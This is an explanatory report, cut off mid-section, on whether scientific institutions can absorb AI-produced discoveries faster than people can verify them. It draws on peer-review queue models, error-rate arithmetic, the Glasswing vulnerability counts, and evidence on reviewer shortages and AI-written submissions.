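# Can scientific institutions absorb discoveries faster than humans can verify them?

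## What it means to verify a discovery and to absorb it

Scientific institutions are the journals, universities, funders and professional bodies through which researchers judge one another's results and decide which to rely on. They developed around results that people produced at human speed. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce results too. In 2026 these systems, some of them guided by mathematicians, disproved two conjectures that had stood for decades, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis (which includes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed) and listed tens of thousands of possible security flaws in software. Whether institutions can keep up depends on what it means to accept a result, and "acceptance" covers several different things.

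### How a result normally enters science

A result starts out as a claim, a statement that someone puts forward before anyone has settled whether it is true. In many fields, researchers first post a preprint, a version of their paper that anyone can read but no journal has assessed. They also send the paper to a journal, where an editor rejects many papers without review and sends the rest to peer reviewers. These are usually two or three specialists, who read the paper, ask for changes and advise for or against publication. As *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) describes it, a few qualified people look at a claim before the rest of the field spends time on it. Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so publication raises the odds that a claim is true but does not establish it.

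The slower steps come afterwards. Another laboratory may repeat the study. Specialists try the result in their own work, where a faulty one tends to fail. Later still, review articles weigh it against other findings, textbook authors include it, and in medicine a committee may add it to guidelines for doctors. Many results skip most of these steps. Nobody repeats most published studies, and a theorem has no experiment to repeat, only a proof that other mathematicians can check.

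People may say at various stages that the field has accepted a result. They may mean that someone has checked the argument, the data or the code and found no mistakes. Even this is hard work. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) separates a claim's validity from its novelty and significance, and argues that validity often takes a reviewer the most effort to assess, because the reviewer has to trace a long chain of reasoning that the paper does not make fully explicit.

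People who call a discovery verified may instead mean that repeating the study gave the same result, which an error check cannot show. When a large collaboration repeated published psychology studies, only 36% gave a statistically significant result the second time, according to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026).

Or they may mean that experts understand the result and can explain why it holds. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) reports that independent researchers ran that check within hours and expect that understanding the proof may take years.

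People can believe a result that has not been verified, as many mathematicians long believed the Riemann hypothesis without a proof to check. They can also use a result without understanding it. Doctors gave general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium without one. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) offers both treatments as examples of findings that are verified but not yet understood.

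"Accepted" can mean checked for error, replicated, understood, believed or used, and two sides can't settle whether science is keeping up if one means checked and the other means used. Two narrower terms help avoid this confusion. *Verification* is work, done independently of the claim's producer, that gives good reason to think the claim is true or shows that it is false. Error checks and replications both count. *Absorption* means that researchers in a field cite a result, teach it, build on it or act on it in practice. Understanding and belief often help a field absorb a result, but the definition requires neither.

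This definition of verification is stricter than some because it requires the check to be independent. Heidari and Mohseni count the authors' own validation, but an author who misread the data once may well misread it the same way again.

A *discovery* is a new and true claim, whether or not anyone has yet established that it is true. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed regular bursts in the trace from a radio telescope and could not say what they were. Her supervisor Antony Hewish and others then worked out that they came from a new kind of object, a pulsar. Duede and Friedman use the case in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* to argue that discoverers need not understand what they have found, and that AI systems can therefore be discoverers too. Who deserves the credit matters less here than the fact that the finding came before the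 grounds for relying on it.

### Checked without being used, used without being checked

If verification always came first and absorption always followed, the distinction would be idle. In fact all four combinations occur.

| | Absorbed | Hardly absorbed, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked** | The AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | Software flaws that security firms have confirmed and programmers have mostly not repaired |
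| **Unchecked** | The Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, as an assumption in other theorems | Possible software flaws that no outside firm has reviewed and no programmer has received |

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, and mathematicians expected the largest possible number to grow barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced arrangements that exceed this expected number by a factor of a fixed power of *n*. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians posted a short version of the argument that they had verified, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the result was absorbed into the literature within weeks. The same people checked the argument and made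 it readable, so their work both verified the result and helped others absorb it.

In the opposite corner of "absorbed", number theorists spent decades proving theorems that hold only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The right-hand column needs more explanation because its cases come from software security. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which its models search widely used programs for security flaws. Each report is a small empirical claim that a program misbehaves dangerously on a particular input. A security firm verifies the claim by reproducing the fault. The program's maintainers, who look after its code, absorb the claim by releasing a fix.

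Anthropic's running count (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had released repairs for 629. Even if every repair was for a confirmed flaw, only about one in ten confirmed flaws would have been repaired.

Other counts look worse. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found 217 entries marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that total findings rose by 11,813 in the two months to 2 November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. The gap between 217 and 629 comes from how fixes are counted. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German trade report,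 notes that the larger number covers every repair maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data of its own. The 629 figure is the better measure of absorption because it includes repairs released without a reply.

Not all of the 4,866 reported flaws belong in the "checked" row either, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside review. This can leave the checking to the recipient. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, worked through 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability.

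Confirmed flaws have been verified, but many are not yet absorbed because they get stuck at the reporting or patching stage. The count lists only 1,862 reviewed findings as reported to maintainers, and Anthropic says it holds back many confirmed bugs for lack of capacity. Once a flaw is reported, the maintainers still have to write, test and release a patch. Some of the shortfall is harmless, since the confirmed total includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that a maintainer sees no need to fix. Roughly 28,000 other candidates are neither verified nor absorbed. No outside firm has reviewed them, Anthropic has not reported them, and nobody knows how many are real.

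### Why finding and checking differ in cost

Anthropic calls human triage, the sorting of real flaws from false alarms, "the rate limiting step" because its models find candidates faster than people can confirm them. But checking can also take far less effort than discovery, as a result from July 2026 shows.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, rules that take a point in space and compute a new point from it using only addition and multiplication. From such a map one can calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. If it is never zero, the map never merges points that lie very close together. The conjecture, which Ludwig Kraus stated for two dimensions in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller for any number in 1939, says that if the determinant is a constant other than zero, then some other polynomial map undoes the first one completely. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician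 at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions, found with the company's model Claude Fable, for which this fails. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the condition. Yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can reverse it. Anyone with school algebra can confirm that the three points land together. At the second point, 1 + xy equals −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4, and the other two coordinates are zero. Checking the determinant takes more patience or a computer. By the next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had checked the whole argument in Isabelle,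 a program that verifies proofs step by step.

Finding the map was harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For polynomials of this size, the determinant could have contained terms up to degree 18, and about 1,300 coefficients all had to be zero for it to be constant. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such an example, and called the check itself "extremely quick".

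The same conjecture also shows that the effort needed to check a result depends far more on the kind of evidence than on the subject or the difficulty or fame of the problem. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts how earlier mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, proposed proofs of the conjecture in which others later found subtle errors. Anyone can test a counterexample because it is a single object, whereas checking a general proof requires following every step, and one bad step can go unnoticed for years.

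At the other extreme is the claim that taking a certain pill daily for ten years cuts the share of people who have a heart attack from 10% to 8%. A researcher or a language model can write that claim in a minute. To test it directly, doctors would have to randomly assign people to the pill or a placebo and follow them for ten years. By the standard formula, they would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Smarter analysis could not shorten the wait, because for most of that time the data would not exist. The doctors could measure cholesterol after six months, but then they would be verifying a different and weaker claim. Cory-Wright argues more generally, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, that laboratories, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow at the pace of AI-generated ideas.

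Most papers fall somewhere between the polynomial map and the pill. Ma argues that many worthless papers of this kind never used to appear because even a plausible one took expertise and months of labour. AI reduces the work of producing a paper more than the work of checking it, and every new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat the check. Submissions to major publishers have been growing by around 20% a year or more, according to figures in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026).

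### How long one claim takes, and how many a field can handle

A slow check, as with the pill, doesn't necessarily hold science up, because the time one claim takes is separate from the number of claims a field can handle. If a health system had the money and patients to start a hundred ten-year trials every year, it would finish a hundred every year from the tenth year on, though each answer would still take ten years.

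The reverse also happens. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with computer-checked proofs, including a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, in a specialised branch of algebra. The computer had checked that the proof established its formal statement, but a person still had to judge whether that statement, 223 lines of Lean, matched the conjecture as mathematicians understand it. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right reader could read the statement in an afternoon. But that reader has to be an expert in that branch of algebra, read Lean fluently and be willing to spend days judging another organisation's claim. Very few people qualify, and four weeks after the release the result was still in dispute.

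Kallel and El Louadi write the limit as H/a, where H is the number of expert hours available in a given period and a is the number of hours one competent check takes. If twenty people can each spare 50 hours a year and a check takes 25 hours, the field can check 40 claims a year. This is its *capacity*, the number of claims it can verify to a stated depth in a given time. If 400 claims arrive that year, the 360 left unchecked are the *backlog*. Halving the depth of each check would double the capacity, but more errors would be missed. More or faster readers would help verify Connes's conjecture but not the pill.

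### Two questions in one

This report's question has two parts. The first is factual, and asks whether institutions such as journals, laboratories and hospitals can put results to use before people have verified them. Number theorists who built on the Riemann hypothesis show that this sometimes happens, though they stated their assumption openly, and a hospital has no comparable way to give a patient a treatment on the condition that it works. The second is whether institutions would be right to do so, which depends on whether their trust would be warranted, meaning that they have good reason for it. The two answers can differ, because a field could be able to absorb unverified results but unwise to do so, or could be slow to absorb them when it already had enough reason to trust them.

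## Checking as a limited rate: queues, triage and false results

When claims arrive faster than a field can check them, either they wait or each gets a less thorough check. Simple mathematics can describe both outcomes.

### A journal that can review 100 papers a month

Suppose papers reach a journal at random times, and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time in months from a paper's arrival to its decision is one divided by the journal's spare capacity, or 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of papers the journal can review in a month and λ is the number that arrive. By Little's law, the average number of papers in the system is λ multiplied by that average time.

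| Papers arriving per month | Mean time from arrival to decision | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 months (3 days) | 9 |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps growing | Grows by 10 a month |

If a journal can review 100 papers a month, a 10% rise in submissions, from 90 to 99 a month, makes the delay ten times as long. This happens because papers arrive unevenly. A journal with room for ten more papers a month quickly clears the backlog from a busy week, while one with room for only one more stays behind for a long time. Quiet weeks don't make up for it, because reviewers can't work ahead on papers that haven't been submitted.

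When the journal receives 110 papers, the formula no longer applies. After a year about 120 papers are waiting, and a new one waits a little over a month. After ten years 1,200 are waiting, and the wait is a year. The delay in the first year is close to the long-run delay of a journal that receives 99, so an editor who watches only the delay may not notice the overload for some time.

The model treats the journal as a single reviewer who handles one paper at a time. A real journal has many reviewers who work in parallel and take weeks over each paper, so those weeks must be added to the times in the table. But the wait for a free reviewer rises steeply as spare capacity runs out.

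### Reviewing every paper, less thoroughly

Reviewers with 110 papers and time for 100 could stop the backlog from growing by spending about 9% less time on each paper, but they would make more mistakes.

The key measure here is the positive predictive value, the share of accepted claims that are true. It depends on the base rate, p, which is the share of all claims submitted for checking that are true. If the check passes a share s of true claims and a share f of false ones, the positive predictive value is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). John Ioannidis used a version of this formula in his 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*.

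Suppose 10,000 claims go through a check that passes 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones:

| Base rate | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |

The check is equally good in both rows. The accepted claims are less reliable in the lower row only because many more false claims reach the check. If AI makes plausible but false claims easier to produce than true ones, the literature can therefore deteriorate even if every reviewer works as carefully as before. If AI systems are right more often than people, the literature will improve because a smaller share of the claims under review will be false.

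Now suppose 20,000 claims arrive, 10% of them true, and reviewers have time to check only 10,000 properly. If they check a random half, they accept 800 true claims and 450 false ones, and the other half waits. If they spend half as long on each claim, they can check all 20,000. Suppose this quicker check passes 70% of true claims and 15% of false ones. They then accept 1,400 true claims and 2,700 false ones, so only 34% of what they accept is true. The extra 600 true results come with 2,250 extra false ones, which is worthwhile only if a true result does at least 3.75 times as much good as a false one does harm. A chemist choosing which compounds to test next might accept that many false results, but a hospital shouldn't. *On Performance of Peer Review for Academic Journals* (2018), which models reviewers' time as the scarce resource, likewise finds that too many submissions can lower the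 overall standard of journals.

Reviewers can do better than either option by deciding which claims deserve more of their time, a practice called triage. In the 1% case, 575 claims passed the check, most of them false. If other reviewers check just those 575 again, equally well and independently, about 64 true claims and 25 false ones remain, and the share of true claims rises from 14% to 72%. This adds less than 6% to the work, but 36 of the original 100 true claims are now lost instead of 20. If the second reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the first, many more false claims survive.

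*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper by Belinda Mo, proposes triage in three tiers. Software would check every result for consistency and basic statistical mistakes, people would inspect a random sample and anything the software flagged, and high-stakes claims would get a full review. *Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science* also proposes prediction markets, in which people bet on whether a claim will hold up. All such schemes need a sign of quality that takes less work to read than the paper takes to check, and AI may make some of the traditional signs useless.

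### Why cheaper papers can mean less verified knowledge

One traditional sign is how ambitious a paper is. In an October 2026 model, the economist Peter Achim examines what happens when AI makes ambitious papers easy to produce.

In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, which can be thought of as the number of experiments in it. A paper with more scope is potentially more valuable, but it takes the researcher more effort and gives reviewers more to examine. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Researchers want deeper review because it confirms more of the sound results, and they choose their scope accordingly.

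Reviewers volunteer their time before they know which paper they will receive, so the number of hours they offer depends on how much knowledge an average hour of reviewing establishes.

The editor wants to establish as much knowledge as possible with the available review hours, and an hour spent on a strong paper establishes more than one spent on a weak paper. But if strong papers get a much better review, weak researchers have a reason to match their scope. To prevent this, the editor has to make sure the extra scope takes a weak researcher at least as much effort as the better review is worth.

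Suppose the better review is worth 5 to a weak researcher and each extra experiment costs 1. If the editor demands five extra experiments, the researcher no longer gains from imitation. If AI cuts the cost of an experiment to 0.1, the editor has to demand fifty, and reviewers have to check them all. Achim proves that as production gets cheaper, using this method to preserve any fixed advantage for strong papers eventually requires more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

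The editor could instead make imitation less rewarding by reviewing strong papers less deeply and weak papers more deeply. That also wastes time, because an hour spent reviewing a weak paper establishes less than an hour spent reviewing a strong one.

Achim argues that even the best compromise eventually gets worse. If an editorial rule is the best one for a date when production is already very easy, the editor could have used the same rule slightly earlier, when imitation was harder and weak researchers would have been less tempted to imitate. The rule would have established just as much knowledge from the same hours, so the best rule at the earlier date must have been at least as good as the best rule at the later one.

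Reviewers then add to the loss by offering fewer hours, because each hour of reviewing establishes less. In one version of the model, if 1% more reviewer time would add 0.5% more verified knowledge, this cutback makes a small loss a third larger, so a 3% loss becomes about 4%.

None of this happens if the editor can see quality directly. Weak researchers then gain nothing from imitation, and the editor can give each paper the review it merits. Making papers easier to produce only makes it easier for researchers to take part, so verified knowledge rises, or stays level once reviewer time is the only limit. The harm in Achim's model therefore comes from the editor's inability to see quality. It doesn't require a surge in submissions, because the number of researchers is fixed and each submits one paper, so a journal could suffer this loss while its queue stayed the same length.

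The theorem implies a decline in verified knowledge only once research becomes easy enough to produce, and Achim does not estimate when that is. Before then, making research easier to produce can increase verified knowledge, because more research becomes worth doing. The later decline can also stop once an editor treats all papers alike, because the editor cannot become any less selective. Even if verified knowledge declines, society may not be worse off overall, because easier research also frees researchers' time.

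### Is reviewer time the only way to verify?

Achim's most important assumption is that AI reduces the work of producing a paper but not the work of reviewing it. This holds far better in some fields than in others. It hardly matters for the Jacobian counterexample, which a computer can check almost at once, but AI would do little to shorten the ten-year trial of a pill.

Achim also shows that better verification technology increases verified knowledge, however easy or hard production is, and that reviewers respond by offering more time. He does not work out what happens when production and verification both get easier at once, which is the situation research fields face. The result would depend on which improves faster.

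The computer scientist Martin Monperrus argues in a short essay that AI must do the checking, because human reviewers will otherwise burn out and start approving work without reading it. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." Mo objects that if people can't trust AI-generated science without verification, they can't trust AI-generated verification either, so verification has to end in human judgment.

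Mo is right that the chain of checking ends with people, but that doesn't mean people have to check every verdict. They can give an AI checker papers with known errors and measure how many it catches, which takes about the same human time whether the checker then reads a hundred papers or a million. The test is less informative if new papers contain different kinds of error, or if the checker shares blind spots with the system that wrote them. Monperrus explains why human checking would fall behind but gives no evidence that AI checking is accurate, which has to be measured.

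Two other assumptions in the model are questionable. It assumes that researchers always want deeper review, but an author who suspects that a result is false may prefer a quick review. Close scrutiny alone would then deter weak papers, and the editor would have less need to demand scope. The model also counts only the knowledge that peer review establishes, although another laboratory can later verify a result by repeating an experiment that reviewers barely looked at.

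### When poor reviews attract more papers

Achim holds the number of papers fixed, but in Bergstrom and Gross's *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026), it depends on how accurate the reviews are. In their basic model, an elite journal publishes a fixed share of a community's papers. Authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are, and they submit if the reward of publication, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, exceeds the cost of submitting.

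In one of their examples, the journal publishes 20% of all papers and an author gains five times as much from publication as they lose by submitting, so authors submit whenever they have at least a one-in-five chance of acceptance. If authors and reviewers both judged quality perfectly, authors would submit only the best fifth of papers, and the journal would accept them all. If review outcomes were random, every author would have a one-in-five chance and would submit. The journal would publish the same number of papers, but reviewers would read five times as many.

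Real reviews lie between these extremes, and Bergstrom and Gross argue that a heavier reviewing load makes them more random. When submissions rise, editors have to use less suitable reviewers or give the good ones more work. Reviews then become less accurate, which makes long shots more attractive, so submissions rise again. This loop amplifies any initial increase and makes a temporary surge slower to fade. In an earlier version of the paper, *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), they note that the loop could in principle continue until every author submitted every paper, but they think this unlikely.

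Having several elite journals adds to reviewers' work, because authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, where new reviewers start again. In one numerical example, the published papers get better because journals can be more selective, but reviewers do more work. Inaccurate reviews add still more work, because authors learn little from a rejection and have good reason to try again.

The weakest step in the loop is the assumption that more submissions make reviews less accurate. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) describes an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which two panels reviewed the same papers and disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. When the organisers repeated it in 2021 with five times as many submissions, the rate of disagreement was the same. This is evidence against a simple link between volume and error, but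 it does not rule out the loop, because a conference that recruits reviewers as fast as it gains papers may not increase each reviewer's load.

### Fees, quotas and other remedies

A submission fee discourages authors from submitting papers that are unlikely to be accepted. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals charged one in July 2026, including 34 of the top 50 but only one of the bottom 50. The median fee was $143. He points out that waiting also discourages authors, so a slow journal can deter as many of them as a fast one with a smaller fee.

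A fee that shortens one journal's queue may lengthen another's. If half of rejected authors resubmit after each rejection, to at most five journals in total, the average paper is submitted 1.94 times. If all of them resubmit and no journal accepts, it is submitted five times. Fourie concludes that a fee reduces total reviewing only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that use fewer reviews per paper.

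A flat fee doesn't solve Achim's problem either, because a weak researcher pays the same whether or not they imitate a strong one. A fee that rises with a paper's scope can replace the deterrent that was lost when research became easier to produce. In the example above, charging about 4.5 more for a paper with five extra experiments would deter imitation without demanding fifty. Bergstrom and Gross warn that fees tend to favor authors whose institutions can pay, and that a journal that charges more may lose its best authors to competitors.

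A quota limits how many papers each author may submit. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, reports that the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions a month per submitter on 1 October 2026. In his model, a quota can improve submissions as well as reduce their number, because authors submit their best drafts. Suppose an author's drafts are spread evenly in quality between 0 and 1, and the author may submit two. The best two of ten drafts have an average quality of about 0.86, and the best two of twenty about 0.93. If AI gives authors more drafts to choose from, the journal gets better papers without reading more of them.

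If all authors were equally sensitive to price, a fee that produced the same number of submissions would do slightly better than the quota, at 0.90 for ten drafts, because an author with four good drafts could submit all four. But authors differ in their sensitivity to price. In the ten-draft example, the quota does at least as well as the fee once the standard deviation of that sensitivity reaches about 15% of its average.

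The quota works only if authors can rank their own papers. Lawford cites evidence that they can, at least in machine learning, where authors' rankings predicted later citations better than review scores did. But a quota reveals only which of an author's papers is best, and that paper may still be weak. A quota also doesn't limit the number of authors. *California Management Review* added fees in September 2026 after finding its own caps insufficient.

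Achim's result depends on quality being hidden, and better screening reveals some of it. He shows that early information about quality increases verified knowledge if authors can't fake it, and that this information becomes more valuable as production gets easier. One form of screening is an editor's quick rejection of weak papers, which helps authors, readers and reviewers in Bergstrom and Gross's example with a single journal. Journals that share reviewers use it too little, because each journal gets the full benefit of a review it requests, while the reviewer's fatigue affects them all. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* proposes removing some papers by lottery before review. That raises the quality of what a journal publishes only if reviewers become sufficiently more accurate when they have less to do, and the NeurIPS result gives some reason to doubt that they would.

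Journals could also pay for more reviewing. Bergstrom and Gross cite trials in which modest payments sped up reviews, but warn that payment may drive away people who had reviewed out of duty. Fees would not always fund much. If a journal charged $143 per paper, sent every paper to three reviewers and passed on all the money, each reviewer would get about $48.

Reducing the effort needed for verification has the broadest support from these models. It raises capacity in the queue model and lets people establish more in the same hours in Achim's model. It would also weaken Bergstrom and Gross's loop, as long as the easier checks were no less accurate. Fees and quotas mainly limit how many submissions reviewers receive, so they can protect the quality of checking but can't by themselves make room for a large increase in true and useful results.

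### Will the gap grow 30,000 times?

Mo estimates that the gap between what AI agents produce and what people can check could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. The blog post *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?* repeats this range and says that the exact numbers are speculative but the gap is certain to grow.

The calculation starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time the task takes a person. That length had been doubling about every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. Over five years, the slower pace would produce at least eight doublings, or a 256-fold increase, and the faster pace would produce fifteen, or a 32,768-fold increase.

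Mo calls this a simple extrapolation and says that it holds human checking capacity constant. It also leaves out any help that AI gives with checking and assumes that the doubling continues for five more years. More seriously, it treats task length as a measure of output. An agent that moves from one-hour tasks to 250-hour tasks might write one much better paper rather than 250 papers, and METR's measurement doesn't show how long that paper would take to check.

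The growth of submissions suggests a much smaller increase. At 20% a year, roughly the recent rate at major publishers, submissions would grow to about 2.5 times their current number in five years. This excludes AI output that never reaches a journal, so it may understate how much needs checking. But an increase far smaller than a factor in the hundreds can still cause an overload. A journal that can review 100 papers a month but receives 110 falls steadily behind unless it raises its capacity, turns papers away or checks them less thoroughly.

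## Peer review by people and by AI

A peer reviewer works mainly from the text of a paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, reports that reviewers in a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, spent a little under two hours on each paper. That is enough time for a specialist to ask whether the study's design could answer its question, whether the statistics suit the data, and whether the conclusions go further than the results, but not to redo the analysis, let alone the experiment.

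Reviewers skip some checks even when they have everything they need. A mathematical proof is all on the page, yet Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that reviewers rarely check in full the proofs submitted to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) add in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that reviewers short of time often don't inspect the code or compare the paper with earlier literature.

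A reviewer who is good at finding mistakes may be poor at recognising important ideas, so evidence that reviewers catch errors does not show that they can judge whether a paper matters.

### How many errors human reviewers find

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average, and 16% found none. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are, or when they have to sign their reports, and neither changed the number of weaknesses they found.

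Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. They sent every reviewer the same three papers in turn, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some took a course or worked through a training package after the first paper, but this helped very little. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may improve error detection slightly.

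Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. This flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments could undermine the whole trial. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

Reviewers appear to do no better at finding natural errors, though these may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of real randomised trials.

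These figures are for one reviewer, and journals normally use two or three. If three reviewers each independently found 30% of the errors, together they would catch about 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious flaws.

### More papers and fewer willing reviewers

Achim collects recent submission figures for two large publishers and for arXiv, and Jayaram and colleagues give them for three machine-learning conferences.

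| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million | More than 4.2 million | About 20% |
| Springer Nature | About 2.4 million | 3.1 million | More than 30% |
| arXiv (preprints) | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14% |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined | 32,628 | 45,354 | 39% |

Jayaram and colleagues estimate about 73,900 submissions to the three conferences in 2026, a further rise of 63%. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

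The totals include resubmitted papers as well as new research, and some of Springer Nature's growth in 2025 came from taking market share from other publishers. But resubmitted papers need reviewers too. According to its parent company, RELX, Elsevier published just over 795,000 articles in 2025, fewer than one for every five submissions. Editors and reviewers therefore spend much of their effort on papers that the journal rejects.

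Reviewers are refusing invitations more often. In one large submission system whose figures Achim cites, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. To get two reviews, an editor had to send about five invitations in 2018 and nine in 2024. The decline began well before AI could write papers. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

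In the same submission system, the number of review invitations more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted halved. Reviewers there seem to have agreed to about as many reviews as before, or slightly more, so the falling acceptance rate doesn't mean that people are reviewing less.

Some journals have begun to reject papers solely for lack of reviewers. In December 2026 the computational biologist Stephen Turner published one such rejection letter in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*. The unnamed journal had not assessed his paper. It explained that submissions had risen dramatically and that its reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace". This is a single case, but the queue model predicts such rejections from a journal that would rather turn papers away than let its backlog grow.

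Other institutions have recruited more reviewers. According to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about double the previous year's number, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 members. A conference can recruit like this partly because its authors can also review. The new recruits may not review as well as the existing members.

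### What AI did to one journal

The most detailed account of the pressure on peer review comes from the management journal *Organization Science*. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (*More Versus Better*, 2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran the abstracts and reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote.

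Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the increase from pre-ChatGPT levels may be larger. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, and papers with more of it accounted for the whole increase.

The papers that relied most on AI did badly. Editors rejected without review 70% of the submissions whose abstracts scored above 70% for AI writing, compared with 44% of those scoring below 15%. They invited revisions of 3% of the first group and 12% of the second. Light use of AI did no visible harm, since papers scoring between 15% and 30% did about as well as those with the lowest scores.

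When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and editors' decisions disappeared, so the study doesn't establish that AI makes papers worse. Authors with weaker papers may instead use AI more. The cause hardly matters for the journal's workload, because somebody has to read the papers either way.

The journal coped by adding volunteers, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Reviewers' individual workloads stayed about the same, but more than 30% of reviews now contain some AI writing. These reviews are harder to read and focus more on theory and less on data. They had no measurable effect on which papers the journal rejected, and Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignore them.

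Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied research output across science, using preprints posted on three servers up to June 2024. According to Gartenberg and colleagues, the study found that researchers who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints than those who did not. Achim gives a range of 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the researcher. The study also found that more sophisticated prose went with a better chance of later publication among papers people wrote themselves, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. This may do more damage to triage than the increase in output, because an editor who skims for good writing to decide what deserves a proper review would now be misled by some of the most polished submissions.

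### Can AI find the errors?

A shortage of reviewers would matter less if AI systems could do the checking, but in 2025 they were not close to being able to. The best model at the time found 21% of the errors in SPOT, a collection of published papers with mistakes serious enough to lead to corrections or retractions.

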